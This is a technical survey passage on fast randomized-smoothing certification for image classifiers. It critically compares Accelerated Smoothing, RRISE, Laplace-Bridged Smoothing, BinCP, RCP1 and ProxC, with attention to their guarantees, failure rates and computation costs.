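Sharing noise is the simplest way to share work between inputs. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) propose a form of smoothing that stays valid despite rounding errors. To save time, they draw 100,000 noise samples for one image and reuse them for all the others.

This saves only the work of generating noise. The network still has to run a forward pass on every noisy copy of every image. Storing 100,000 noise vectors takes about 1.2 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 and 60 gigabytes for ImageNet. For large images, it is easier to draw one vector, add it to every image in the test set, and then draw the next.

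Sharing noise vectors across images preserves each image's guarantee. The 100,000 vectors used for an image are still independent of one another, so the Clopper-Pearson bound still fails with probability at most α. But the errors on different images are now correlated, because a set of vectors that leads to an overestimate of p_A for one image may do the same for similar images. With 10,000 images and α = 0.001, there are on average at most ten false certificates, whether or not the noise is shared. With fresh noise for each image, the number will almost never exceed 25. With shared noise and nearly identical images, all 10,000 certificates could be false in one run out of 1,000 and none in the other 999.

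The guarantee also requires that nobody chooses an image after seeing the noise. If a system reuses its noise vectors and an attacker learns them, the attacker can search for an image on which those vectors produce too high an estimate of p_A. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) studies a related threat, in which the attacker tampers with the random-number generator that supplies the noise.

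### Accelerated Smoothing

Sharing the votes saves much more computation than sharing the noise. Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, ran a noise-trained network on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 training image and recorded the fraction of votes each class received. They then trained a second network, called a surrogate, to predict these fractions from the clean image. Training minimized the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

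To certify a new image, the method first runs the base classifier on 100 noisy copies to find the top class. The surrogate then predicts the vote shares in a single pass. If the surrogate's top class is different, the method abstains. Otherwise it multiplies the top class's predicted share by 100,000, treats the result as a count of real votes, and computes the Clopper-Pearson bound and the radius as CERTIFY would.

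Certification took 18 to 25 milliseconds per image, depending on the size of the surrogate, compared with 11.5 seconds for CERTIFY with 100,000 copies. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe this as a speed-up of nearly 600 times. But collecting the training votes took 180 to 190 hours, and training the surrogate took another 15 to 70 minutes, so the method saves computation overall only after about 60,000 new images.

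The average certified radius (ACR) stayed much closer to CERTIFY's than a simple cut to 100 copies would allow. These are the results for the smallest surrogate, a ResNet20:

| σ | CERTIFY, 100,000 copies | Accelerated Smoothing | CERTIFY, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.275 | 0.244 | 0.124 |
| 0.25 | 0.435 | 0.390 | 0.206 |
| 0.50 | 0.524 | 0.494 | 0.275 |
| 1.00 | 0.541 | 0.499 | 0.271 |

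### Predicted counts are not votes

Many of the individual radii behind these averages are too large. At σ = 0.25, the ResNet20 surrogate overestimated the sampled radius on 20.8% of test images, by 0.139 on average, and underestimated it on 33.1%. The analysis includes only images where both radii were above 0.25. Some of the apparent gains in certified accuracy probably come from these overestimates. At σ = 0.5, the surrogate certified 33.0% of images at radius 0.75, while CERTIFY certified 32.4% from real votes.

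Bhardwaj and colleagues correctly point out that a predicted radius can exceed the sampled radius without exceeding the true one, because more samples would also raise the sampled radius. However, the overestimated images had an average sampled radius of about 0.53, and unlimited sampling would raise such a radius by only about 0.01. Most of the 0.139 overestimate is therefore above the true radius given by p_A.

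The Clopper-Pearson bound cannot correct the surrogate's prediction error, because it accounts only for the randomness of independent votes. The prediction error stays the same however many votes the user assumes. Multiplying the predicted share by ten million instead of 100,000 would raise the lower bound and the radius without adding any evidence about the image. The 100 real votes do not correct the error either, because they only confirm the class and are not used to calculate the radius.

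So for a new image, there is no bound on the probability that the estimated radius is too large. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate's estimates need a stronger mathematical basis. They also say a deployed system should keep using the smoothed classifier for predictions and use the surrogate only to estimate radii.

### How RRISE trains its surrogate

RRISE (Robust Radius Inference via a Surrogate Estimator) adds the missing correction. Park and colleagues also train a surrogate on vote shares, usually from 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. They measure how far its predictions overshoot on a separate set of images and subtract a margin from every later prediction.

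The surrogate q has the same architecture as the base classifier and starts from its weights. In the main experiments, only its last layer is trained further. If p̂_k is the share of noisy copies of an image that voted for class k, and q_k(x) is the surrogate's prediction from the clean image x, training minimizes the cross-entropy

−Σ_k p̂_k log q_k(x).

This is called soft-label training because the target is a full set of shares, such as 90% cat, 8% dog and 2% fox, instead of the single label "cat". The loss is lowest when the predicted shares equal the target shares.

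Park and colleagues prefer cross-entropy to the Jensen-Shannon divergence because cross-entropy is linear in the target shares, so random errors in the vote counts cancel on average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence turns these errors into a small systematic error in the training signal, but that error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of votes per image, and should be slight at n = 10,000.

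### Conformal calibration

The correction uses conformal calibration, a general method for bounding a model's next error using its past errors. It assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Images drawn independently from one distribution satisfy this assumption.

RRISE calibrates the surrogate once, before deployment:

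1. It takes M images that the surrogate did not see in training and records the surrogate's top class and the probability q_A assigned to it.
2. It runs the base classifier on noisy copies of each image, counts the votes for the surrogate's top class, and computes a Clopper-Pearson lower bound that fails with probability at most β.
3. It subtracts this lower bound from q_A. The difference, called the residual, shows how far the surrogate overshot.
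4. It sorts the residuals from smallest to largest and sets an offset d equal to the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. If this residual is negative, d is zero.

With M = 999 and γ = 0.01, the offset d is the 990th smallest residual. If RRISE also sampled votes for a new image and calculated its residual, exchangeability would make that residual equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It would therefore have at least a 99% chance of being no larger than d.

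RRISE never has to sample those votes. For each new image it runs the surrogate once and reports the radius

σΦ⁻¹(q_A − d),

or abstains if q_A − d is at most one half. With σ = 0.25, q_A = 0.97 and d = 0.02, the radius is 0.41.

### What the guarantee is over

Park and colleagues prove that

P(p_A ≥ q_A − d) ≥ 1 − β − γ.

The probability is over the random choice of the calibration images, their noise and the new image, so the guarantee is marginal, not pointwise.

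With 1,000 calibration images and γ = 0.249, the surrogate's actual rate of excessive residuals varies across random calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points.

A second result in the paper is that, for images with a positive radius, with the same probability, the surrogate's class matches the smoothed classifier's and the smoothed classifier returns that class throughout the certified ball. This holds because q_A − d is a lower bound on the probability of the surrogate's class, and two classes cannot both have a probability above one half.

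The proof bounds the share of all images that receive a false certificate, although the wording suggests a bound on the error rate among certified images. If half of the images get certificates and the permitted failure rate is 25%, as many as half of the certificates could be false. Limiting the error rate among certified images would require a different calibration.

### Certified accuracy and the 25% failure rate

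Park and colleagues compared RRISE with CERTIFY using 10,000 noisy copies on four datasets. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing in ten classes, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives the certified accuracies they report at radius 0:

| Dataset | σ | CERTIFY, 10,000 copies | RRISE, one pass | Gap, in percentage points |
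|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.25 | 87.63% | 87.44% | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.10 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 0.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 27.98% | 27.43% | 0.55 |

Both methods were allowed a failure rate of 25%, which is 250 times the usual 0.1%. For CERTIFY this hardly matters. At a 90% vote share with 10,000 copies, tightening the failure probability from 25% to 0.1% reduces the radius by only about 0.04σ. For RRISE it matters a great deal, as the offsets at stricter levels show:

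| Permitted failure rate | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Since q_A cannot exceed 1, an offset of d limits the radius to σΦ⁻¹(1 − d). On CIFAR-10, this limit is about 2.1σ at a 25% failure rate but only 0.25σ at 1%. An offset above 0.5 rules out every certificate. The offset exceeds 0.5 on CIFAR-100 at failure rates of 5% and 1%, and on Tiny ImageNet at 1%, so RRISE certifies nothing in those settings. Most of the surrogate's errors are small, but a few are very large, and the offset must cover them when the failure rate is low.

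The paper nonetheless reports the same certified accuracy at every failure rate, including 33.91% on CIFAR-100 with an offset of 0.76. By the paper's definition, the 33.91% should be zero. The reported numbers are probably the surrogate's ordinary accuracy. If so, the gap of at most 0.84 points shows that the surrogate classifies images almost as accurately as the smoothed classifier, but doesn't show that it certifies almost as many.

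In some cases, the certified accuracy can be calculated from other results in the paper. On CIFAR-10 at a 1% failure rate, all certified images have a calibrated probability between 0.5 and 0.75. The paper reports that 65.3% of images fall in this range and that the surrogate classifies 84.1% of them correctly. The certified accuracy is therefore about 55%, not 70%, and every certified radius is below about 0.07. The same calculation at a 10% failure rate gives about 24% on CIFAR-100 and 22% on Tiny ImageNet.

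The base classifiers may also have made the comparison easier. Park and colleagues trained them at twice the certification noise or more, for example at σ = 0.5 for certification at σ = 0.25. Cohen and colleagues had found that certified accuracy falls when the training and certification noise levels differ, although too much training noise seems less harmful than too little.

### CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

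Park and colleagues applied the same calibration step to Accelerated Smoothing and compared it with RRISE. They report that Accelerated Smoothing reached 17.76% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 22.37% on Tiny ImageNet, so RRISE's accuracies are 1.91 and 1.23 times as high. These ratios have the same problem as the accuracies. The offsets for Accelerated Smoothing were 0.98 and 0.65, so it could not have certified any image in either dataset.

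They attribute the failure to the Jensen-Shannon loss, but the starting weights seem to matter more. In this comparison, RRISE's surrogate started from the base classifier, while the Jensen-Shannon surrogate started from random weights. When both started from the base classifier, the Jensen-Shannon surrogate's reported accuracy rose to 40.04% on CIFAR-100 and 29.06% on Tiny ImageNet, above RRISE on both. When RRISE started from random weights, its offsets rose to 0.73 and 0.57, so it certified nothing either.

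The loss may still have some effect, since the Jensen-Shannon surrogate needed larger offsets than RRISE even when both started from the base classifier. However, the two also differed in which layers they trained, since RRISE trained only the last one. Training all of RRISE's layers from the same starting point reduced its offset on CIFAR-100 from 0.16 to less than 0.01 at the 25% failure rate, so the main experiments did not use the best setting for calibration.

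### When RRISE saves computation

RRISE replaces up to 10,000 forward passes per image with one, but it first has to collect votes for the whole training set. On CIFAR-10, this takes 500 million forward passes (10,000 for each of 50,000 images). Training the last layer adds less than 0.01% to that total.

Each training image takes as many passes as certifying a new image with CERTIFY, so RRISE starts to save computation overall once it has processed about as many new images as there were training images. That is 50,000 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 60,000 for FashionMNIST and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

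The paper estimates that on CIFAR-10, RRISE breaks even with methods that adapt the number of samples to each image after about 180,000 to 210,000 images. These figures assume loose settings that use 2,400 to 2,800 copies per image. At the stricter settings used in the paper's accuracy comparison, the same formula gives about 69,000 to 85,000 images. For a user who only needs a decision at one small radius, RRISE would break even only after a million images compared with a sequential test that averages 500 copies per image, and its guarantee would still be weaker.

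The base classifier and noise level must stay fixed. Changing the base classifier would require new vote counts, a new surrogate and a new calibration.

### Inputs that an attacker has changed

RRISE's calibration covers only ordinary test images. An attack causes different problems depending on whether RRISE issues the certificate before or after it.

Suppose RRISE certifies a clean picture of a cat at radius 0.4, and an attacker then changes the picture by 0.3. If the certificate is correct, the smoothed classifier g still returns "cat". But the deployed system runs the surrogate once on the altered picture instead of running g, and there is no proof that the surrogate won't return "dog".

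*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) notes that the smoothing proof requires the same smoothed classifier to classify both the clean and perturbed inputs. RRISE's certificate meets this condition for g, but not for the answers that users receive. The system could fix this mismatch by using Cohen and colleagues' PREDICT for its answers, at about 100 passes per image, and the surrogate only for the radius, but most of the passes would then go to prediction.

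If the attacker alters the image before RRISE certifies it, the attacker can search for an image on which the surrogate predicts a much larger majority than the noisy votes give. Selecting an image for its large residual breaks exchangeability, so the guarantee does not cover it. CERTIFY avoids this problem because its bound holds for every image the attacker chooses before CERTIFY draws the noise.

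Park and colleagues list changes in the input distribution as a limitation and suggest monitoring the deployed system or recalibrating it. These measures can work for gradual changes, such as a new camera, but an attacker can adapt to each new calibration. Calibrating on attacked images would cover new images produced by the same attack, but not by a different one. Guaranteeing an average error rate against every small perturbation requires a method that accounts for the attack during calibration.

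### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Lin and colleagues' Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS) approximates how noise would change the base classifier's outputs and draws its samples from the approximation. It needs neither a trained surrogate nor a large set of vote counts, and it is meant to work with networks never trained on noisy images.

The method first separates the last layer, with weight matrix W, from the rest of the network. The earlier layers turn an image x into a list of features φ(x), and the last layer turns the features into logits, Wφ(x). LBS then replaces the earlier layers with a straight-line approximation around the clean image:

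φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε.

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of each feature's slope with respect to each pixel. Under this approximation, Gaussian noise in the image becomes Gaussian noise in the logits. The mean of the noisy logits is Wφ(x), the logits of the clean image, and the noise contributes σ²WJJᵀWᵀ to their covariance. LBS adds further terms for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.

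The next step converts this Gaussian distribution of logits into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. A Dirichlet distribution for K classes has K positive parameters. If class k has mean logit μ_k and variance v_k, its parameter is

a_k = (1/v_k) · (1 − 2/K + (e^(μ_k)/K²) Σ_j e^(−μ_j)).

This conversion is called the Laplace bridge. A class with a higher mean logit gets a larger parameter, and smaller variances make the draws more alike. The formula ignores correlations between the logits of different classes.

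LBS then draws 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution. For three classes, one sample might be 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, which counts as a vote for the first class. LBS counts these votes, computes a Clopper-Pearson bound and converts it into a radius with the usual formula. On CIFAR-10, each sample is a list of ten numbers, so drawing it takes far less computation than running a 110-layer network.

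Lin and colleagues describe the saving as nearly an order of magnitude. On an A100, LBS cut certification time from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image (14 times faster) and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image (11 times faster). LBS helps most on small devices. On a Raspberry Pi 4, it certified an image with SqueezeNet in 1.4 seconds, a 494-fold speed-up.

In the same experiments, LBS was only about twice as fast as Voráček's betting method, a sequential test that samples the real network. The betting method took 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 24.9 seconds on ImageNet.

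### Does the certificate cover the real network?

The reported certified accuracies are much higher than those of ordinary smoothing. In this table, σ is 0.5, and both methods use 100,000 samples, from the Dirichlet distribution for LBS and from the real network for CERTIFY:

| Dataset | Method | Noise in training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CERTIFY | No | 8.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
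| CIFAR-10 | CERTIFY | Yes | 63.4% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LBS | No | 85.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |
| ImageNet | CERTIFY | No | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | CERTIFY | Yes | 56.5% | 45.4% | 34.6% |
| ImageNet | LBS | No | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.5% |

The rows for networks trained without noise test LBS directly. With σ = 0.5, a radius of 1.0 requires the correct class to win at least 97.7% of the noisy votes. LBS predicts that 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images meet this requirement, but CERTIFY, which counts the real network's votes, found essentially none. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because 100,000 votes determine p_A to within a fraction of a percentage point.

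So the LBS radii do not follow from the real network's p_A and are not valid randomized-smoothing certificates. The 0.1% failure probability covers only the draws from the Dirichlet distribution. Drawing more samples makes the bound more precise for that distribution but does not bring the distribution closer to the network.

Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution given by Gaussian logits when the variance of the logits is small. Their theorem does not bound the error from replacing the network with a linear approximation, which their derivation justifies only for small noise.

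In these experiments, noise at σ = 0.5 is about as large as the CIFAR-10 image it is added to. A typical noise vector has a norm of about 28, the same as that of a uniformly mid-grey image. The slopes at the clean image are therefore a poor guide to how a deep network behaves that far away.

A simplified version of LBS shows what it measures instead. Suppose there are two classes, and leave out the weight uncertainty and the Dirichlet step. Let m be the top class's margin on the clean image and s the slope of the margin, measured as the norm of its gradient. Under the straight-line approximation, noise gives the margin a standard deviation of σs, so p_A = Φ(m/(σs)). The radius is then

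σΦ⁻¹(p_A) = m/s.

The noise level cancels out, leaving the distance at which the margin would reach zero if the network were linear. This distance estimates the robustness of the ordinary, unsmoothed network, and it can be far too high because a real network's margin may fall much faster along a curved path.

Another experiment also suggests that LBS does not reliably estimate the noisy votes. Training a network with noise makes its votes more consistent, which greatly raises CERTIFY's certified accuracy. LBS's certified accuracy should also have risen if it estimated those votes reliably, but it fell modestly when Lin and colleagues tested it on noise-trained networks. They suggest that noise training makes the logits less suited to the Laplace bridge.

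LBS could still help decide how to sample. If its prediction set only the opening bets of a sequential test, as a learned prior does, a poor prediction would lengthen the test but not make the certificate false. The final radius would then depend on the real network's votes, so the user would still have to run the network on the noisy samples.

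## 2025 to 2026: one noisy pass per input with a guarantee on average

RRISE also takes a single pass per image, but its guarantee doesn't cover images that an attacker has altered. Soroush Zargarbashi, Mohammad Sadegh Akhondzadeh and Aleksandar Bojchevski, of the CISPA research centre and the University of Cologne, develop methods that account for the attack during calibration. The latest, ProxC (November 2026), uses one noisy pass to decide whether an image's predicted label can be trusted at a target radius. It limits how often the system approves a label that an attacker has flipped, usually to 5%, but only on average over images.

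ProxC grew out of two earlier methods, BinCP and RCP1, which return sets of labels instead of certificates.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's output into a set of labels that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses, such as 90%. It needs labelled calibration images that were not used to train the network and a score for how well each label fits an image, usually the network's probability for that label.

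With 999 calibration images, the method looks up the score of each image's true label and takes the 100th smallest as its threshold. The set for a new image contains every label whose score is at least the threshold. If the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, the set misses the true label at most 10% of the time, by the same ranking argument behind RRISE's calibration.

This guarantee holds for any network, but a poor network produces large sets. A set of all ten CIFAR-10 labels always contains the correct label but gives the user no information, so researchers compare methods by their average set size.

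An attacker can break the guarantee by altering the image so that the true label's score drops below the threshold. A robust conformal prediction set still contains the true label with the chosen probability after any change of norm up to r. A certificate concerns the predicted label rather than the true one, but both need a limit on how far an attack can shift the network's output, which randomized smoothing provides.

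### BinCP: yes-or-no outcomes instead of average scores

Earlier robust methods averaged each label's score over noisy copies of the image, typically 2,000 to 10,000 of them, and bounded how far an attack could move that average. Bounds on an average of continuous scores are loose, as with the Bernstein bound in LVM-RS. The methods also needed many bounds to hold at once, for the calibration images and for each possible label of the new image, so each bound got only a small share of the error budget.

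*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) introduced BinCP, which turns each label's score on a noisy copy into a yes if it is at least τ and a no otherwise. The prediction set contains every label that gets a yes on at least a share p of the copies. The user fixes p, for example at 0.6, then chooses the largest τ at which enough calibration images keep their true label in the set.

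An attack of norm r can lower the probability of a yes from p to no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

by the same argument that gives CERTIFY its radius. BinCP therefore lowers the required share to this value. With p = 0.6, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, a label needs a yes on 40% of the copies instead of 60%. If the true label reaches 60% on the clean image, it reaches 40% on every altered version.

The required share is the same for all images, so BinCP computes this worst case only once. CAS, an earlier method from the same group, computes a worst case for every calibration image. BinCP can also use the tighter Clopper-Pearson bound because its outcomes are yes-or-no. In one simulation, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski found that this bound had a smaller error with 100 samples than the Bernstein bound with 250.

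They compared the average number of labels per set on CIFAR-10, with 2,000 noisy copies for both methods:

| σ | Radius | Coverage | CAS | BinCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 90% | 2.79 | 2.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 95% | 6.75 | 3.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 90% | 7.82 | 3.48 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 90% | 3.27 | 2.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 90% | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 95% | 9.29 | 5.32 |

The sets from CAS grow quickly as the number of copies falls below 2,000, whereas BinCP still gives small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150. On ImageNet, CAS returned all 1,000 labels at 90% coverage even with 2,000 copies.

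### RCP1: certifying the whole procedure

Even 150 passes per image is a lot for a large model. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) reduced the number to one. Its method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction on the noisy versions with a stricter threshold.

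BinCP has to estimate, for each image, how often a label would get a yes under noise. RCP1 never estimates this. It applies the smoothing bound to the coverage of the whole procedure:

1. Adding independent noise to every image leaves the images exchangeable. If the user calibrates for coverage κ′, the set for a noisy clean image therefore contains the true label with probability at least κ′, averaged over images and noise.
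2. For one particular image, let b be the probability, over the noise added to it, that the set contains the true label. Nobody knows b for any image, but its average is at least κ′.
3. Whether the set contains the true label is a yes-or-no outcome that depends on the noisy image. An attack of norm r can therefore lower b to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) − r/σ).
4. This expression is a convex function of b. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average. The average coverage under attack is therefore at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ′) − r/σ).
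5. To guarantee coverage κ under attack, the user chooses κ′ so that Φ⁻¹(κ′) = Φ⁻¹(κ) + r/σ.

Guaranteeing 90% coverage at r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 requires calibrating for 96.3%. In the experiments, the sets contained the true label of unattacked images 96.6% of the time.

The stricter target also limits the radius. At r = 0.75 and σ = 0.5, RCP1 must calibrate for 99.73% coverage, which takes at least 369 calibration images. The CIFAR-10 experiments used about 205, so RCP1 returned all ten labels.

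Zargarbashi and colleagues found that RCP1's sets are about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 copies. With 2,000 copies, BinCP produces smaller sets. At σ = 0.5, they average 2.84 labels at radius 0.25 and 3.52 at radius 0.5, compared with 3.74 and 5.30 for RCP1.

On an H100 GPU, the diffusion model and classifier that Carlini and colleagues combined take 33 seconds to process 1,000 ImageNet images once, and 71 minutes to process 128 noisy copies of each. A user can put some of the saved time into running a better network, which makes the sets smaller. With an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the sets average 18 labels at radius 0.12, and only 12% contain a single label.

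RCP1's guarantee is weaker than BinCP's. If BinCP's rule accepts the true label on the clean image, it also accepts that label on every altered version, apart from sampling error. RCP1 guarantees only that coverage stays high on average over the noise. Two runs on the same image can return quite different sets, and an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break the coverage guarantee.

### ProxC: a cheap test in place of the certificate

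*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses the same argument to replace the certificate itself. Its method, ProxC (short for "proxy certificate"), first labels an image by majority vote over the network's predictions on 50 noisy copies. It then runs the network on one more noisy copy and accepts the label if the network's probability for that label exceeds a threshold λ. Otherwise it abstains or falls back on the full certificate.

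A high probability on one noisy copy does not prove robustness, so the guarantee depends on how ProxC sets λ. ProxC sets it using conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022. This method extends conformal prediction, which limits how often a prediction set misses the true label, and can limit the average of any bounded loss that shrinks as the user makes a setting stricter.

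The loss in ProxC is a false approval, which occurs when an attacker has flipped the label and the test approves it anyway. Let ρ be the permitted rate of false approvals, 5% by default. Calibration needs a few hundred clean images but no labels. For each image i, ProxC runs the full certificate at the target radius and sets c_i = 1 if the image passes and 0 if it fails. It also adds noise to the image once and sets a_i(λ) = 1 if the test would approve the noisy copy at threshold λ, and 0 otherwise. It then chooses the smallest λ for which

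[1 + Σ_i a_i(λ)(1 − c_i)] / (n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − r/σ).

The sum counts the images that the test approves but the certificate does not cover. The extra 1 counts the new image as if it were also a false approval.

With ρ = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 2.7%. If there are 500 calibration images, the test may approve at most 12 that lack a certificate.

### Why the limit holds under attack

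If an attacker flips a clean image's label by changing the image by at most r, the full certificate cannot have covered the clean image, since it would have ruled out the flip. The false approval therefore belongs to the group with c = 0, and the attacker cannot change this because c depends only on the clean image.

The attacker can still make approval more likely. If the test approves noisy copies of the clean image with probability b, the smoothing bound limits this probability after the attack to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + r/σ). This function is concave in b, so the same bound holds for the average over images, by the argument used in RCP1 with the inequality reversed. Calibration keeps the average approval rate on clean images at or below Φ(Φ⁻¹(ρ) − r/σ), so the attack can raise it to at most ρ.

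Unlike RRISE, ProxC requires only the clean image that the attacker started from to resemble the calibration images. For a new image, ProxC doesn't need the clean version or its certificate.

The proof assumes that the approval test is the same for the clean and the altered image, but the algorithm in the paper can break this assumption. It tests the probability of whichever class won the 50-copy vote, so the test changes if the label flips. Suppose that "cat" wins 51% of the noisy votes on a clean image, always with a low probability, and "dog" wins the other 49% with very high probabilities. During calibration, the test would never approve "cat". A tiny change to the image could make "dog" the winner, and the test would then approve about half of the noisy copies. Testing the highest probability of any class, which Zargarbashi and colleagues give as a simple example of a proxy, would avoid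 this problem.

The 50-copy vote is another weak point. The full certificate guarantees the smoothed classifier's class, but the vote can pick the wrong class when two are nearly tied. PREDICT would usually abstain in that case.

In an experiment with attacked CIFAR-10 images, the false-approval rate was at most 0.7% at radii from 0.06 to 0.50, below the 5% limit. The attack was designed only to fool the smoothed classifier, so an attack that also aimed for approval might succeed more often.

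### Results on ImageNet

The main comparison uses a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5 and a target radius of 0.14. The certified ratio is the share of all test images that receive a certificate or approval, whether or not the label is right.

| Method | Certified ratio | Passes for the certificate | Passes including the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
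| ProxC with fallback | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

ProxC alone reduces the number of passes in the certification step by a factor of 1,950, but the total number of passes by a factor of only 39, because choosing the label still takes 50 passes. It approves 14 percentage points fewer images than ordinary smoothing certifies. Certified accuracy falls by less, from 56.1% to 48.5%.

With fallback, the system runs full certification on every image that the single-pass test rejects. Its certified ratio is 2.29 percentage points higher than that of ordinary smoothing, but this is not an improvement, because the difference consists entirely of images that the single-pass test accepts and full certification would reject. Some of these images may still be robust.

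The average of 829 passes assumes that the test rejects 39.9% of images. The ratio of 56.11% for ProxC alone implies a rejection rate of 43.9%, which would raise the average to about 907.

Calibration takes little computation. Using 500 images with 2,000 passes each requires a million passes, and ProxC alone saves that many after about 500 new images, a hundredth of the number RRISE needs on CIFAR-10.

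ProxC is much less useful at larger radii:

| Radius | Ordinary smoothing | ProxC alone | Approved without a certificate | Passes with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% | 72.9% | 4.17% | 523 |
| 0.14 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 2.29% | 829 |
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 46.3% | 1.25% | 1,042 |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 29.0% | 0.26% | 1,512 |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | none | none | not given |

As the radius grows, an attacker can raise the approval rate further, so calibration has to be stricter on clean images. The right-hand side of the inequality is 0.4% at radius 0.50 and 0.08% at radius 0.75. At 0.75, ProxC would need about 1,200 calibration images before it could approve anything, but the experiments used 200 to 500.

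A variant called ProxC-H does better at these radii. It runs many noisy copies of each calibration image, so it can bound the effect of an attack on each image separately instead of only on the average. With a diffusion model and a vision transformer, it raised the certified ratio at radius 0.50 from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary smoothing. At radius 0.75, it raised the ratio from zero to 38.9%. Each calibration image needed 20,000 noisy copies, but a new image still needs only one pass after the label.

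Another variant, ProxC-A, uses the same noisy pass for the label and the approval, so it needs only one pass in total. Its calibration does not require the full certificate. Its guarantee covers a label that depends on one random draw, so the label for the same image may change from run to run.

ProxC also works with other kinds of noise. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested it on a news classifier, where the attacker inserts words and the smoothing deletes words at random. The full certificate covered 89.3% of texts against one insertion and 61.8% against three, while ProxC approved 70.7% and 23.9%.

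### Comparison with stronger guarantees

The baseline in these experiments draws all 1,950 certification votes for every image, although ProxC makes only a yes-or-no decision at one radius. Sequential tests make the same decision with far fewer votes and keep the pointwise guarantee. At r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the threshold on p_A is only 0.61, so for an image with p_A = 0.90, Wald's ideal test needs about 32 votes, fewer than the 50 that ProxC uses for the label.

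Voráček's betting test, capped at 1,950 votes, would therefore probably use fewer passes than ProxC with fallback, without requiring any false approvals. Zargarbashi and colleagues call such tests complementary because they would also speed up ProxC's calibration and fallback, but leave the combination to future work. ProxC alone would still have an advantage on images near the threshold, where a sequential test needs thousands of votes.

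LipNeXt, an alternative that doesn't use sampling, reaches a certified accuracy of 41.2% at about the same radius, with one pass and a pointwise guarantee. ProxC reaches 48.5%, but it takes 51 passes and allows false approvals. LipNeXt needs a specially built network, whereas ProxC works with any network that tolerates noise.

### What the 5% covers

ProxC's 5% limit in the ImageNet comparison is 50 times CERTIFY's customary 0.1%, which applies to each input separately.

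The 5% is an average over images and over possible calibration sets. A user has only one calibration set, and its false-approval rate may be higher than 5%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0, Zargarbashi and colleagues drew 500 different calibration sets of 500 images each. The false-approval rate averaged 5.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.93 percentage points, so many sets exceeded the limit. With 100 images per set, the standard deviation was 2.29 points. The full certificates used in calibration can also be wrong, which raises the limit to about 5.1%.

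Like RRISE's failure rate, the 5% is a share of all images, so if the test approves 56% of them, almost 9% of the approvals may be false.

These errors can concentrate on particular classes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, 6% of all approved images had no certificate, compared with 12% for cats and deer. On ImageNet at the same radius, approved images without a certificate made up 4.3% of all images in the worst 100 classes and none in the best 100. Approvals just above the threshold were the least reliable. On CIFAR-10, 10% to 11% of images with scores between 0.66 and 0.88 were approved but had no certificate, compared with 0.1% of images in the highest-scoring tenth.

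Like RRISE's, the limit also stops holding when the distribution of clean images changes, until the user recalibrates. Recalibration is fairly easy because it needs only a few hundred recent images and no labels. But the images must be clean, and a user whose system is already under attack may struggle to tell which ones are.

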